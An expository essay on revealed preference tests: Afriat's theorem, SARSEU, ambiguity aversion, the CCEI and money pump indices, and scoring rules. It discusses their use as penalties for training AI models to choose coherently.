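Afriat's theorem covers only bundles of goods at fixed prices. *A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Nishimura, Ok and Quah, 2016) extends it to choices from any menu. It replaces "more goods" with any relation that defines when one option is objectively better than another. For lotteries over money, this relation can be first-order stochastic dominance: one lottery dominates another if, for every amount, it gives at least as high a chance of winning that amount or more, and for some amount it gives a higher chance.

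Their axiom combines the agent's choices with this relation. It forbids any chain of choices and objective comparisons from leading to an option objectively better than the one where the chain began. They prove that choices satisfy this axiom if and only if some complete and transitive ranking fits the choices and respects the objective comparisons. If there are finitely many menus, then under mild technical conditions a continuous utility function fits too.

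Suppose an agent chooses a 50% chance of $20 over a 90% chance of $12, and an 80% chance of $12 over a 60% chance of $20. The two menus have no lottery in common, and either choice makes sense by itself. But a 90% chance of $12 is better than an 80% chance of it, so together the choices rank a 50% chance of $20 above a 60% chance of $20. The 60% chance dominates the 50% chance, so no utility function consistent with dominance fits both choices.

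This test is weaker than a test of expected utility. Allais's two choices pass it because the ranking A, B, D, C, from best to worst, fits them and puts every lottery above those it dominates. Nishimura and colleagues also apply their theorem to spending over time and to payoffs that depend on uncertain events.

Their result lacks two advantages of Afriat's theorem. The proof shows that a utility function exists without constructing it, and the function need not be concave. In many settings concavity has no meaning, because public policies, for example, can't be averaged the way shopping baskets can. Even for shopping baskets, their method can produce a ranking that no concave function fits. Suppose a consumer buys two different bundles of equal cost at the same prices. A concave utility function that explains both purchases makes every mixture of the two equally good, but their ranking can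 make the two purchases the only best choices.

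## How can beliefs and utility be tested together?

De Finetti's theorem covers the probabilities an agent states, and Afriat's covers what the agent buys. An agent can pass both tests even if its purchases are inconsistent with those probabilities.

Suppose an agent gives rain and dry weather a probability of 0.5 each, which is coherent. The agent has 8 tokens to spend on tickets. A rain ticket costs 2 tokens and pays $1 if it rains. A dry ticket costs 1 token and pays $1 if it doesn't. The agent buys 3 rain tickets and 2 dry ones. A single purchase can't violate GARP, so the agent passes both tests. But the agent could have bought 2 rain tickets and 4 dry ones for the same 8 tokens. At the agent's own probabilities, that would give an even chance of $2 or $4, which is clearly better than an even chance of $3 or $2.

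### The theorem

Echenique and Saito study purchases of this kind with any finite number of states. For each state there is a ticket that pays $1 if that state occurs. The data are the ticket prices and the portfolio the agent bought on each occasion, and the agent always spends the whole budget. They prove that the data satisfy the Strong Axiom of Revealed Subjective Expected Utility (SARSEU) if and only if they fit SEU with a concave, strictly increasing utility function and a probability measure that gives every state a positive probability. The same utility function and probabilities must explain every purchase.

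The axiom comes from the first-order conditions for the best portfolio. Let μₛ be the probability of state s, pₛ the price of its ticket, xₛ the payoff the agent buys there, and u′(xₛ) the utility that a little more money would add at that payoff. At the best portfolio,

μₛu′(xₛ) = λpₛ for every state s.

The multiplier λ is the expected utility that one more token would add. It has to be the same in every state, because otherwise the agent could gain by moving tokens from one kind of ticket to another.

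Nobody observes μ, u′ or λ. But since u is concave, a larger payoff never has a higher marginal utility than a smaller one. If the agent buys more in state s than in state t on the same occasion, dividing one condition by the other gives

pₛ/pₜ = (μₛ/μₜ) × u′(xₛ)/u′(xₜ) ≤ μₛ/μₜ.

So the agent must consider s at least pₛ/pₜ times as likely as t. If the agent buys 3 rain tickets and 2 dry ones, for example, it must consider rain at least twice as likely as dry weather.

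Now suppose the prices are reversed on a second occasion, and the agent has a larger budget:

| Purchase | Price of rain and dry tickets | Tickets bought | Cost | Cost of the other portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 1 | 3 and 2 | 8 | 61 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 20 and 21 | 62 | 7 |

The second purchase reveals a preference for (20, 21) over (3, 2), and the first reveals no preference between them. GARP therefore holds, and by Afriat's theorem some utility function over portfolios fits both purchases. But the second purchase contains more dry tickets than rain tickets even though dry tickets cost twice as much, which implies that dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain. The first purchase implies that rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather, so no probability measure fits both.

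SARSEU extends this reasoning to contradictions spread over many purchases. It concerns lists of comparisons, each with one payoff on the left and another on the right. The two payoffs may come from different states, different purchases or both. The axiom applies to every list in which

1. the left payoff is larger than the right one in every comparison,
2. each state appears on the left as often as on the right, and
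3. each purchase appears on the left as often as on the right.

For such a list, the product of the ratios of left price to right price must be at most 1.

Each clause removes one of the unknowns. Clause 1 and concavity imply that marginal utility is no higher on the left than on the right, so each price ratio is at most (μ on the left / μ on the right) × (λ on the right / λ on the left). When we multiply these bounds, the probabilities cancel by clause 2 and the multipliers cancel by clause 3, so the product of the price ratios is at most 1. This proves the forward direction for smooth utility functions, and a similar argument covers functions with kinks. In the example, the comparisons 3 > 2 and 21 > 20 satisfy all three clauses, but the product is 2/1 × 2/1 = 4.

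To prove the reverse direction, Echenique and Saito take logarithms, which turns the first-order conditions into sums of unknowns. These conditions and the requirement that marginal utility never rises with the payoff form a linear system. If the system has a solution, the marginal utilities are the slopes of a concave utility function that fits the data. If it has no solution, a result similar to Gordan's theorem gives weights that prove the system is contradictory. When the logarithms of the prices are rational, the weights can be whole numbers. Listing each comparison as many times as its weight then produces a list that violates SARSEU. An approximation argument covers other prices. A linear program can therefore check the axiom without going through all the lists.

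SARSEU uses only the purchases, so it can't detect a conflict with probabilities the agent has stated. *Supplement to “Savage in the Market”* (Echenique and Saito, 2015) describes a version for known probabilities, which a designer can use to detect such conflicts. It divides each price by the state's probability and drops clause 2, since the probabilities no longer need to cancel. With stated probabilities of 0.5, the prices 2 and 1 become 4 and 2. The comparison 3 > 2 then gives a ratio of 2, so the first purchase alone shows a violation.

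### Utility that depends on the state

The purchases in the table make sense if money is worth more in some kinds of weather. Suppose rain and dry weather are equally likely, and each dollar adds 1 unit of utility when it is dry. When it rains, each of the first 3 dollars adds 3 units, perhaps because they pay for a taxi home, each of the next 17 adds 1, and each further dollar adds ¼. This agent buys exactly 3 rain tickets at the first prices and exactly 20 at the second, and spends the rest of its money on dry tickets.

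Echenique and Saito also have a theorem for this wider class. Its axiom keeps clauses 1 and 3, but requires both payoffs in each comparison to come from the same state. Here the only such comparisons are 20 > 3 and 21 > 2. Both have the second purchase on the left, so no list of them can satisfy clause 3, and the weaker axiom holds.

This standard no longer tests whether the agent has one set of beliefs. If we doubled the probability of one state relative to the other and halved the utility of money there, the agent would buy the same portfolios. Even the narrow standard can't test beliefs if prices vary too little. If every payoff in one state is larger than every payoff in the other, no list that satisfies clause 2 can include a comparison between the two states, so SEU and state-dependent utility fit the same data.

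An agent can violate SARSEU because its utility isn't concave, even if its beliefs are consistent and its utility doesn't depend on the state. Suppose the agent buys (1, 2) at prices of 1 and 2, and (10, 1) at prices of 1.1 and 2. The product for 10 > 1 and 2 > 1 is 1.1/1 × 2/2 = 1.1, so SARSEU fails. Yet SEU fits both purchases if the states have probabilities of ⅓ and ⅔ and every dollar adds 1 unit of utility except the tenth, which adds 2. Requiring concavity rules out no additional purchases in Afriat's theorem, but it does here, so a penalty based on SARSEU would discourage some risk-seeking that SEU itself allows.

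### Ambiguity aversion

SEU also excludes ambiguity aversion, the tendency to prefer known risks to unknown ones. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, give a version of Ellsberg's paradox for portfolios. We can put numbers on it with Ellsberg's urn, where only the probability of red, ⅓, is known:

| Purchase | Price of black, red and yellow tickets | Tickets bought |
|---|---|---|
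| 1 | 1, 2 and 3 | 2, 3 and 1 |
| 2 | 3, 2 and 1 | 1, 3 and 2 |

Each portfolio costs 11 tokens when the agent buys it and would have cost 13 on the other occasion, so GARP holds. In the first purchase, the agent buys more red tickets than black ones, even though each red ticket costs twice as much. Under SEU with concave utility, red must then be at least twice as likely as black. Red has a probability of ⅓, so black has at most ⅙. By the same reasoning, the second purchase limits yellow to ⅙. Black and yellow must have a combined probability of ⅔, but these limits allow at most ⅓, so SEU with concave utility cannot explain both purchases.

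An agent who considers a range of probabilities and maximises the worst-case expected payoff can make both purchases. Suppose the agent thinks the probability of black is between 1/6 and ½, with yellow making up the rest of the ⅔. For the first portfolio, the worst case is 1/6 for black and ½ for yellow, which gives an expected payoff of 2/6 + 3/3 + 1/2 = 11/6 dollars. Under those probabilities, a token spent on any colour buys an expected payoff of 1/6 of a dollar, so no portfolio that costs 11 tokens can have a better worst case. The same reasoning applies to the second purchase, with black and yellow swapped.

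The paradox depends on telling the agent how many balls are red. Otherwise SEU could fit both purchases with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼ and a utility function in which the first dollar adds 3 units and every later dollar adds 1. So a designer who wants to distinguish ambiguity aversion from unusual beliefs has to tell the agent some of the odds.

Preparing for the worst can't explain the earlier purchases of weather tickets. When a portfolio pays more if it rains, the worst case is the lowest probability of rain that the agent considers possible. The first purchase requires that probability to be at least ⅔. The second requires the lowest probability of dry weather to be at least ⅔, so the highest probability of rain would be at most ⅓, which is below the lowest. Echenique and Saito prove that with two states and two purchases, preparing for the worst never explains anything that SEU can't.

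### Theorems for wider standards

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a representation theorem for agents who prepare for the worst in 1989. Their options assign a lottery to each state, so that options can be mixed. They replace the independence axiom with two weaker ones. The first is that mixing two options with the same sure outcome, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better. The second is that if the agent is indifferent between two options, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. A mixture of a bet on black and a bet on yellow, for example, depends less on the unknown proportion than either bet does. With standard conditions such as completeness and transitivity, these axioms hold if and only if the agent maximizes

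min over μ in M of Σₛ μₛu(xₛ),

where M is a closed, convex set of probability measures. Economists call this maxmin expected utility.

In 2006 Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini weakened the first axiom further. In their version, replacing one sure outcome with another in both mixtures doesn't change the ranking if the proportions stay the same. The agent then minimizes Σₛ μₛu(xₛ) + c(μ) over all probability measures, where c(μ) is larger for measures the agent takes less seriously. Maxmin is the special case in which c is zero inside M and infinite outside it.

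Like Savage's theorem, both assume a preference between every pair of options. For finite data, Andrews points to a method published by Matthew Polisson, John Quah and Ludovic Renou in 2020, which reduces the question to conditions on the utility function's values at a finite set of payoffs. If the probabilities are fixed, these conditions are linear, and the utility function need not be concave. If the probabilities are also unknown, the conditions contain products of unknowns, and Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, describe the method as computationally hard. SARSEU avoids this difficulty by taking logarithms, but this requires the utility function to be concave.

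### What people's portfolios fit

Dembo and colleagues applied these tests to an experiment in which 154 people each chose 50 portfolios. One of the three states had a known probability of ⅓, and the subjects knew only that the probabilities of the other two added up to ⅔. For each standard, the researchers computed a score, which is the largest fraction of each budget at which the choices fit. A score of 0.9 means the choices fit if we compare each portfolio only with those costing up to 90% of its budget.

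| Standard | Share of subjects scoring above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| SEU with equal probabilities | 28.6% |
| A one-parameter model of ambiguity attitudes | 39.6% |
| Any preference that respects equal probabilities | 44.8% |
| Any preference that respects the known odds and treats the two unknown states alike | 68.2% |

The one-parameter model divides the ⅔ probability between the worse and the better of the two unknown outcomes. A weight of ½ on the worse outcome gives SEU, and higher weights represent ambiguity aversion. The agent with the urn has a weight of ¾, but for nearly all subjects the best-fitting weight was below 0.65, with a median slightly above ½. A few subjects were much further from SEU. One bought nearly equal amounts in the two unknown states almost every time and scored 0.66 for SEU but 0.85 for the one-parameter model.

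Wider standards always fit at least as well as narrower ones, so the researchers also simulated people who respect equal probabilities but make random errors. The widest standard in the table improved the fit more for the real subjects than for the simulated ones, which suggests that many of the real subjects' departures from SEU were systematic. SEU fit about as well as it did in a similar experiment with 168 people who knew all three probabilities.

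Echenique and colleagues found much less support for ambiguity aversion. In their sample of 501 American adults, 44% made choices that fit some utility function, 1.8% fit SEU and 2.0% fit maxmin, a difference of one person. Allowing for small errors didn't make maxmin fit much better either. Their subjects knew none of the probabilities, and their tests required concave utility. Maxmin can't represent people who seek ambiguity, whereas the one-parameter model can. The two experiments therefore don't settle how much of people's inconsistency would be acceptable under a wider standard.

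### Should a designer enforce SEU?

Andrews thinks full SEU may be too narrow. People reasonably want more money in states where they need it more, which is why they buy insurance. Some might also want an AI system to be cautious when it doesn't know the odds. Gilboa and Schmeidler used several probability measures because an agent may have too little information to settle on one. A penalty for violating SARSEU would push such an agent to act as if it had a single belief anyway.

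The argument for SEU is that it rules out real contradictions that the wider standards allow. An agent that buys as if rain were twice as likely as dry weather on one occasion and half as likely on the next may simply have forgotten its earlier judgement. Both purchases are still acceptable under the state-dependent standard, because different needs could always explain them.

An ambiguity-averse agent can lose money by choosing each portfolio separately, but so can an SEU maximizer, so this kind of loss is no reason to prefer SEU to maxmin. The two portfolios for the urn together pay $3 on black, $6 on red and $3 on yellow. For the same tokens, the agent could have bought 4 black and 3½ red tickets the first time, then 3½ red and 4 yellow, which would pay a dollar more whatever the colour. An SEU maximizer with logarithmic utility who thinks rain and dry weather equally likely spends half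 the budget on each. With 12 tokens and prices of 1 and 2, this person buys 6 and 3 tickets, and with the prices reversed, 3 and 6. The total payoff is $9 in any weather, but buying only the cheaper ticket each time would have paid $12.

Someone who writes synthetic problems can avoid part of the dispute. They can specify that a dollar is equally useful in every state, which removes the usual reason for state-dependent choices. They can also give the probability of every state, which leaves no ambiguity to avoid. Enforcing expected utility is easier to defend on such problems, although someone who accepts Allais's choices would still object. When the odds are unknown, an evaluator can report scores for several standards, as Dembo and colleagues do. Someone designing a training penalty has to choose one, because the penalty will discourage whatever that standard excludes.

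## Is the penalty zero exactly when behaviour can be rationalized?

The most widely used measure of how badly purchases violate GARP gives some violations a penalty of zero, even though Afriat's theorem is correct.

### The Critical Cost Efficiency Index

Afriat introduced the Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI) in 1973. It counts fewer comparisons as revealed preferences. For a number e between 0 and 1, xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ only if pₜ·xₛ ≤ e pₜ·xₜ, and strictly so only if pₜ·xₛ < e pₜ·xₜ. The purchases satisfy e-GARP if no cycle of these preferences has a strict step. Lowering e can only remove preferences, so purchases that pass at one value of e also pass at every lower value. The CCEI is the upper limit of the values that pass, whether or not the purchases pass at that limit. The penalty is 1 − CCEI.

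The consumer in the earlier example buys (4, 2) at prices of 2 and 1, then (2, 4) at prices of 1 and 2, spending $10 each time when the other bundle would have cost $8. The two strict preferences contradict each other when 8 < 10e, or when e is above 0.8. At e = 0.8 neither preference is strict, so the purchases pass. The CCEI is therefore 0.8 and the penalty is 0.2.

With more purchases, we can find the CCEI from the cycles. Each step of a cycle has a ratio, which is what the rejected bundle would have cost divided by the budget. Lowering e below the largest ratio in a cycle removes the step with that ratio and breaks the cycle. The CCEI is therefore the smallest of these largest ratios among all the cycles that violate GARP. Programs often approximate it by trying values of e, but *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (Chen, Lanier and Quah, 2024) shows that the exact value is always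 one of at most T² candidates for T purchases.

*On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) disputes many economists' reading of a CCEI of 0.8 as meaning that the consumer wastes 20% of their income. The question for a penalty's zero set is whether a CCEI of 1 means that GARP holds.

### A violation with no penalty

Suppose the consumer again buys (4, 2) at prices of 2 and 1, then buys (3, 4) at prices of 1 and 2. The first purchase costs $10, and (3, 4) would have cost the same. The second purchase costs $11, and (4, 2) would have cost $8. So the first purchase reveals that (4, 2) is at least as good as (3, 4), while the second reveals that (3, 4) is strictly better. The purchases violate GARP, and no strictly increasing utility function fits them.

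But for any e below 1, the bundle bought on the first trip is not revealed preferred to (3, 4), because (3, 4) cost $10 on that trip, which is more than 10e. This removes the cycle, so the purchases satisfy e-GARP. The CCEI is therefore 1 and the penalty is zero.

Chen and colleagues point out that whatever well-behaved utility function we attribute to such a consumer, some purchase must waste money. If (4, 2) is at least as good as (3, 4), the consumer wasted money on the second trip by paying $11 when a bundle at least as good cost $8. If (3, 4) is better, the consumer could have bought slightly less than (3, 4) on the first trip, spent under $10, and still been as well off as with (4, 2). This second loss can be as small as we like, because (3, 4) may be only very slightly better, but it can't be zero. For any fixed utility function, it adds up if the consumer keeps making the same purchases.

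A weaker standard allows these purchases. The CCEI is 1 exactly when there is no cycle made up entirely of strict preferences. Dziewulski and colleagues report a representation theorem showing that this condition holds if and only if the purchases fit approximate utility maximization, in which the agent may choose a bundle whose utility falls short of another affordable bundle's by up to some threshold. The threshold can vary between bundles, but it can't be large enough to cover the difference in utility between a bundle and one that contains more. So a penalty of zero guarantees a utility function that the agent approximately maximizes, but not necessarily one that it maximizes exactly, as in Afriat's theorem.

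### No continuous penalty can fix this

A small change to the second purchase restores GARP. Suppose the consumer had instead bought (3 + 2d, 4 − d) for some small positive d, which also costs $11. On the first trip, that bundle would have cost 2(3 + 2d) + (4 − d) = 10 + 3d dollars, which is over the budget. The consumer's first choice then doesn't reveal a preference for the first bundle over this one, so the cycle disappears and some utility function fits both purchases.

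Any continuous penalty that is zero whenever a utility function fits is zero for every small positive d, so by continuity it must also be zero at d = 0, where GARP fails. No continuous penalty can therefore be zero exactly when purchases are rationalizable. This is because the zero set of a continuous function is closed, meaning that it contains the limit of any convergent sequence of its members, and the set of rationalizable purchases is not closed.

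Chen and colleagues published this result, using a similar pair of purchases, and generalized it. They showed that if every cycle that violates GARP contains a tie, then arbitrarily small changes to the purchases, with the same prices and budgets, can restore GARP. This is easy to see with two purchases. With many purchases, a change that breaks one cycle might create another, and most of their proof shows that some small change always restores GARP.

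Their result also shows that the CCEI is as accurate as a continuous penalty can be. Any continuous penalty that is zero for all rationalizable purchases must also be zero for every violation that depends on ties, and the CCEI penalty is positive for every other violation. Chen and colleagues call this property essential accuracy. The distance from the actual purchases to the nearest rationalizable ones also has this property, so it is zero in the example too.

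A designer could get a continuous penalty with no false zeros by also penalizing some rationalizable purchases. For instance, the penalty could treat bundles that cost up to 1% more than the budget as affordable, and reach zero only when GARP holds with that margin. But then someone who bought the same bundle twice at slightly different prices could be penalized. Each purchase would count as strictly better than the other, although buying the same thing twice is consistent. Exempting identical bundles wouldn't help much, because nearly identical ones would still incur a penalty.

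### Money pumps

The alternative is to give up continuity. In 2011 Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum proposed the money pump index, which measures how much a trader could extract from a consumer who violates GARP. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, explains the idea as selling upgrades. Someone who buys x₁ when x₂ would have been cheaper is treated as willing to pay at least the difference to swap x₂ for x₁. If another purchase reveals the opposite preference, the trader can charge for swaps in both directions and leave the consumer with the original bundles. For a cycle that violates GARP, the index is

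the sum of pₜ·(xₜ − xₜ₊₁) over the steps, divided by the sum of pₜ·xₜ,

where xₜ₊₁ is the next bundle in the cycle. No term in the upper sum is negative and at least one is positive, so the index is positive for every violation. If GARP holds, it is zero.

In the tie example the first step earns nothing and the second earns $3, on total spending of $21, so the index is 1/7. The table compares it with the CCEI penalty as the second purchase moves along its budget:

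| Second purchase | Its cost on the first trip | GARP | 1 − CCEI | Money pump index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.8, 4.1) | $9.70 | Fails | 0.030 | 0.157 |
| (2.98, 4.01) | $9.97 | Fails | 0.003 | 0.144 |
| (3, 4) | $10.00 | Fails | 0 | 0.143 |
| (3.02, 3.99) | $10.03 | Holds | 0 | 0 |

The money pump index is positive at the tie but drops from 1/7 to 0 as soon as the consumer moves past it. The CCEI penalty changes smoothly but is tiny for the second row, even though the trader could still extract $3.03. So the two penalties differ for purchases near the tie as well as at it.

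When there are several cycles, the designer has to combine their scores. The original proposal was to take the mean or the median. Kader says both are NP-hard to compute exactly, and notes that 25 purchases have about 1.18 trillion potential cycles of length ten alone. Kader's method estimates the mean and median by sampling sets of cycles from which all the others can be constructed. It takes seconds for the 396 households that violate GARP in a well-known supermarket dataset.

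Even a perfect estimate of the mean would be an awkward penalty. One of Kader's examples has three purchases of three goods:

| Trip | Prices | Purchase | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1 and 4 | (1, 1, 2) | $11 |
| 2 | 2, 3 and 1 | (1, 2, 1) | $9 |
| 3 | 2, 4 and 3 | (1, 1, 3) | $15 |

Three cycles violate GARP, with scores of 0.25, 0.125 and 0.2, so the mean is about 0.19. Suppose the consumer buys (4, 1, 1) on the third trip instead, which also costs $15. That bundle would have been too expensive on the other two trips, so two of the three violations disappear. The remaining violation has a score of 0.25, so the mean rises to 0.25. Training on the mean would therefore discourage a change that removes most of the violations. The maximum stays at 0.25, and Kader notes that there is a practical algorithm for it. The maximum still jumps at a tie, because it equals the mean and median when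 there is only one cycle.

Letting the trader use every cycle, including those with steps the consumer couldn't afford, removes the jump. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) develops an index of this kind, based on cyclical monotonicity, a condition stronger than GARP that requires the upper sum to be zero or negative around every cycle. The purchases (4, 2) and (3.2, 3.9) satisfy GARP but violate this condition, because their sum is −0.30 + 3 = $2.70. Cyclical monotonicity amounts to requiring every multiplier in the Afriat inequalities to equal 1, so that an extra dollar is worth the same on every trip. A penalty based on it would be continuous, but it would push a model towards that narrower class of objectives, much as the constant-shares penalty did.

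### Andrews's correction

Andrews corrected the claim about the CCEI penalty between the two versions. In the August version, Andrews acknowledges that a tie can make the CCEI equal to 1 when GARP fails, and the abstract now states only that each penalty is zero whenever behaviour can be rationalized. Andrews considers replacing the CCEI with the money pump indices but finds their jumps unappealing, and instead keeps the CCEI and chooses the questions so that ties don't occur.

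Andrews proves that a CCEI of 1 is equivalent to GARP with probability one, under four conditions:

- The designer draws each trip's prices independently, from a distribution with a density. A density spreads probability over a continuous range, so no single price has positive probability.
- The choice on each trip depends only on that trip's prices and income.
- Income is fixed, or the designer draws it independently of the prices.
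- The agent has a positive income and spends all of it on every trip.

The proof first rules out ties. Suppose the agent bought (3, 4) on one trip and has $10 to spend on another. A tie occurs if (3, 4) would cost exactly $10 at the other trip's prices a and b, so that 3a + 4b = 10. The prices are drawn from a density, independently of the earlier purchase, so they fall on this line with probability zero. There are finitely many pairs of trips, so with probability one there are no ties. Every step of a cycle that violates GARP is then strict, so the largest cost ratio in the cycle is below 1, and so is the CCEI.

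These conditions exclude many natural designs. If the designer draws each price from the whole numbers 1 to 5, the prices 2 and 1 from the example come up 4% of the time. Ties are also common in practice. Murphy and Banerjee (2015), in *A caveat for the application of the critical cost efficiency index*, reviewed four studies of people's choices and found that most violations in three of them had a CCEI of 1. They recommend designing such experiments differently to avoid this.

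The second condition fails if the model can see earlier shopping trips in the same conversation, because it could then base a purchase on earlier prices. It can also fail if training repeats the same questions. A purchase of (2.8, 4.1) in the example has a penalty of 0.03, which falls as the purchase moves towards (3, 4). Moving further doesn't reduce the penalty, so training could leave the model at or near the tie. By then the model's choices depend on all the prices it has trained on, including those of the other trip. Drawing new prices for each evaluation avoids this, because the model can't have adapted to them beforehand.

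Andrews also suggests having a second model propose difficult questions based on the first model's past answers, which conflicts with keeping prices independent. A designer can reconcile the two by adding a little continuous random noise to every proposed price. Ties then have probability zero again if income is fixed and the first model answers each question separately. Asking what share of the budget should go to each good also helps, because shares that add up to 1 spend the whole budget at any prices.

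### Why subjective expected utility has no such gap

Arbitrage profit doesn't have this problem, because coherent probabilities form a closed set. Neither does the penalty for SARSEU, which is more surprising because its theorem is the most demanding of the three. A violation of SARSEU involves only strict inequalities, between payoffs and on the product of price ratios. A small enough change to the payoffs or prices preserves all of them, so a sequence of purchases that satisfy SARSEU can't converge to a violation. A violation of GARP, by contrast, can depend on an exact equality, which an arbitrarily small change can break.

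Chen and colleagues prove that a class of continuous utility functions has a continuous and exact penalty if and only if the purchases it can rationalize form a closed set. SEU with concave utility meets this condition. For any class that meets it, the distance to the nearest rationalizable data works as a penalty, but it may be hard to compute. Andrews gives a penalty for SEU that needs only linear programs. For e between 0 and 1, e-SARSEU counts a comparison only if e times the left payoff is still larger than the right payoff. E is the largest e at which the data satisfy e-SARSEU, and the penalty is 1 − E.

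The earlier purchases of weather tickets were 3 rain and 2 dry at prices of 2 and 1, then 20 rain and 21 dry at prices of 1 and 2. The only lists that violate SARSEU use the comparisons 3 > 2 and 21 > 20 equally often. The first comparison counts as long as e is above 2/3, and the second as long as e is above 20/21. Once e falls to 20/21, the second no longer counts and no violation remains, so E = 20/21 and the penalty is 1/21, or about 0.048.

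Andrews proves that E is 1 exactly when SARSEU holds, and that otherwise it equals the ratio of some pair of payoffs. We can therefore compute E by sorting the ratios and searching among them, solving one linear program at each step. At fixed prices, E is also continuous in the payoffs when they are all positive, but it can jump when some are zero. For example, payoffs of 1 cent and 2 cents have a ratio of ½, as do payoffs a hundred times smaller, but if both are zero there is no ratio to compare. A model that puts all its money on one state could cause such a jump.

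The February version used a different index, which multiplied each price ratio by e and left the payoff comparisons alone. In the example, the product 2 × 2 becomes 2e × 2e, which is at most 1 when e is at most ½, so the penalty was 0.5. That index was also exact, but it jumps. We can see this by moving the second purchase along its budget of 62 tokens:

| Second purchase (rain and dry) | 1 − E | February penalty |
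|---|---|---|
| 20 and 21 | 0.048 | 0.5 |
| 20.4 and 20.8 | 0.019 | 0.5 |
| 20.6 and 20.7 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 20⅔ and 20⅔ | 0 | 0 |

In the last row the payoffs are equal, so the second comparison is gone and SARSEU holds. A concave utility function with a kink at 20⅔ can explain why the agent stops there.

Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, had already proposed an exact measure for SEU. They ask how far beliefs or prices would have to vary between purchases for SEU to fit, and prove that a relaxed version of SARSEU gives the answer. Andrews notes that their measure depends only on the order of the payoffs, so it stays constant until two payoffs change places. In the first three rows of the table, the two purchases require conflicting beliefs, and the conflict doesn't shrink as the payoffs get closer.

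That is a disadvantage for training but can be an advantage for diagnosis. Suppose dry tickets had cost 10 tokens instead of 2 on the second occasion, and the agent had still bought 20 rain tickets and 21 dry ones. To rationalize that purchase, the agent would have to believe that dry weather was at least ten times as likely as rain, which conflicts much more with the first purchase. The measure based on beliefs reflects this, but 1 − E would still be 1/21, because it depends on how far apart the payoffs are, not on how much the agent paid for the difference.

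### When does training need continuity?

Whether the penalty needs a useful slope depends on how it reaches the model. It does if a network outputs a portfolio directly as numbers, because the trainer can then differentiate the penalty with respect to those numbers and adjust the network accordingly. A measure that is constant between jumps has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the numbers. The slope of the penalty 1 − E does show this, since the penalty falls steadily as 20 and 21 approach each other.

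A language model usually answers in text, and a trainer can use reinforcement learning, which samples several answers, scores them and makes the better ones more likely. This method never differentiates the score, so it works even if the score jumps. Suppose the model buys (3, 4) with probability 0.6 and (3.2, 3.9) with probability 0.4 on the second trip of the tie example. Its expected money pump index is 0.6 × 1/7, or about 0.086, which falls smoothly as the first answer becomes less likely. The CCEI penalty is zero for both answers, so training on it would not favour the consistent one.

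Even a yes-or-no GARP check can serve as a reward here, but only if some sampled answers pass and others fail. Early in training, they may all fail and get the same score. A designer can add a fixed amount to 1 − CCEI whenever GARP fails. The resulting penalty is zero exactly when GARP holds, and it still rewards partial progress. It jumps at the edge of the rationalizable set, as any exact penalty for GARP must.

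Jumps also make an evaluation sensitive to rounding. If a model would buy 3.02 units of coffee and 3.99 of milk but rounds both to whole numbers, its money pump index rises from 0 to 1/7, while its CCEI remains 1. An evaluator who reports both the CCEI and the result of an exact GARP check can show that the purchases violate GARP and that a tiny change would remove the violation.

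## What does a low score on a finite batch establish?

If a penalty with the correct zero set is exactly zero, some objective fits the answers the designer collected. But training may leave a small positive penalty, and every batch omits nearly all the questions the designer could have asked. How much a low score establishes therefore depends on what near-coherence guarantees and on whether the questions could have revealed an agent's incoherence.

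### Probabilities that are nearly coherent

The incoherent forecaster who gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain is certain to get a worse Brier score than someone who gives 0.5 to each. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't, so lower is better. If it rains, the incoherent forecaster scores (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.52, and the score is the same if it stays dry. The other forecaster scores 0.50 either way.

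Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove that for every incoherent list of probabilities, some coherent list scores better in every possible world. They also prove that no other list matches or beats a coherent list in every world. Both results hold for any continuous proper scoring rule, meaning one under which forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe.

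For the Brier score, the better list is the coherent point q nearest to the stated list p in squared distance. The proof of de Finetti's theorem showed that (q − p)·(w − q) is at least zero for every world w. Expanding the square then gives

|w − p|² ≥ |w − q|² + |q − p|².

Moving to q therefore improves the score by at least the squared distance moved, which is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 in the example.

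No other list can guarantee a larger improvement. Some probability measure has q as its average world, and under that measure a list f improves the expected score by |q − p|² − |q − f|², which is at most |q − p|². If the arbitrage profit on n events is ε, some coherent list differs from p by at most ε on each event, so the squared distance to the nearest coherent list is at most nε². With a profit of 0.002 on ten events, no other list is certain to improve the total Brier score by more than 0.00004.

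The guarantee doesn't cover every way of becoming more coherent. Answers of 0.9 for rain and 0.2 for no rain have an arbitrage profit of 0.05, half that of 0.6 and 0.6, but their Brier score in dry weather is 1.45 instead of 0.52. Even a repair that keeps the largest change to any answer as small as possible can raise the score. Suppose the forecaster who answered 0.6 and 0.6 also gives 0.55 to a train strike and 0.55 to no strike. Changing the weather forecasts to 0.5 each and the strike forecasts to 0.55 and 0.45 makes all four coherent, and no answer moves by more than 0.1, the original arbitrage profit. If there is no strike, the total Brier score rises from 1.025 to 1.105. Changing all four answers to 0.5 would also bring the arbitrage profit to zero, but it would lower the total score to 1 whatever happened.

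Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel argued in 2017 that partial repair helps too. Moving any part of the way from p to q in a straight line makes the forecaster less incoherent and more accurate in every world. Answers of 0.55 and 0.55 score 0.505, so going halfway brings three-quarters of the gain.

Dragonevskiy extends the result to partial checks. If the lists that pass a check form a closed convex set containing all the coherent ones, moving a failing list to the nearest passing one improves its Brier score in every world. The move may still create a new contradiction. A forecaster who gives 0.6 to rain, to no rain and to "rain and wind" can satisfy the negation check by lowering the first two to 0.5. The total score improves by 0.02 whatever happens, but the forecaster now rates "rain and wind" as more likely than rain. So the additional violations that Paleka and colleagues found after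 repairing negation alone don't by themselves show that the forecasts had become less accurate.

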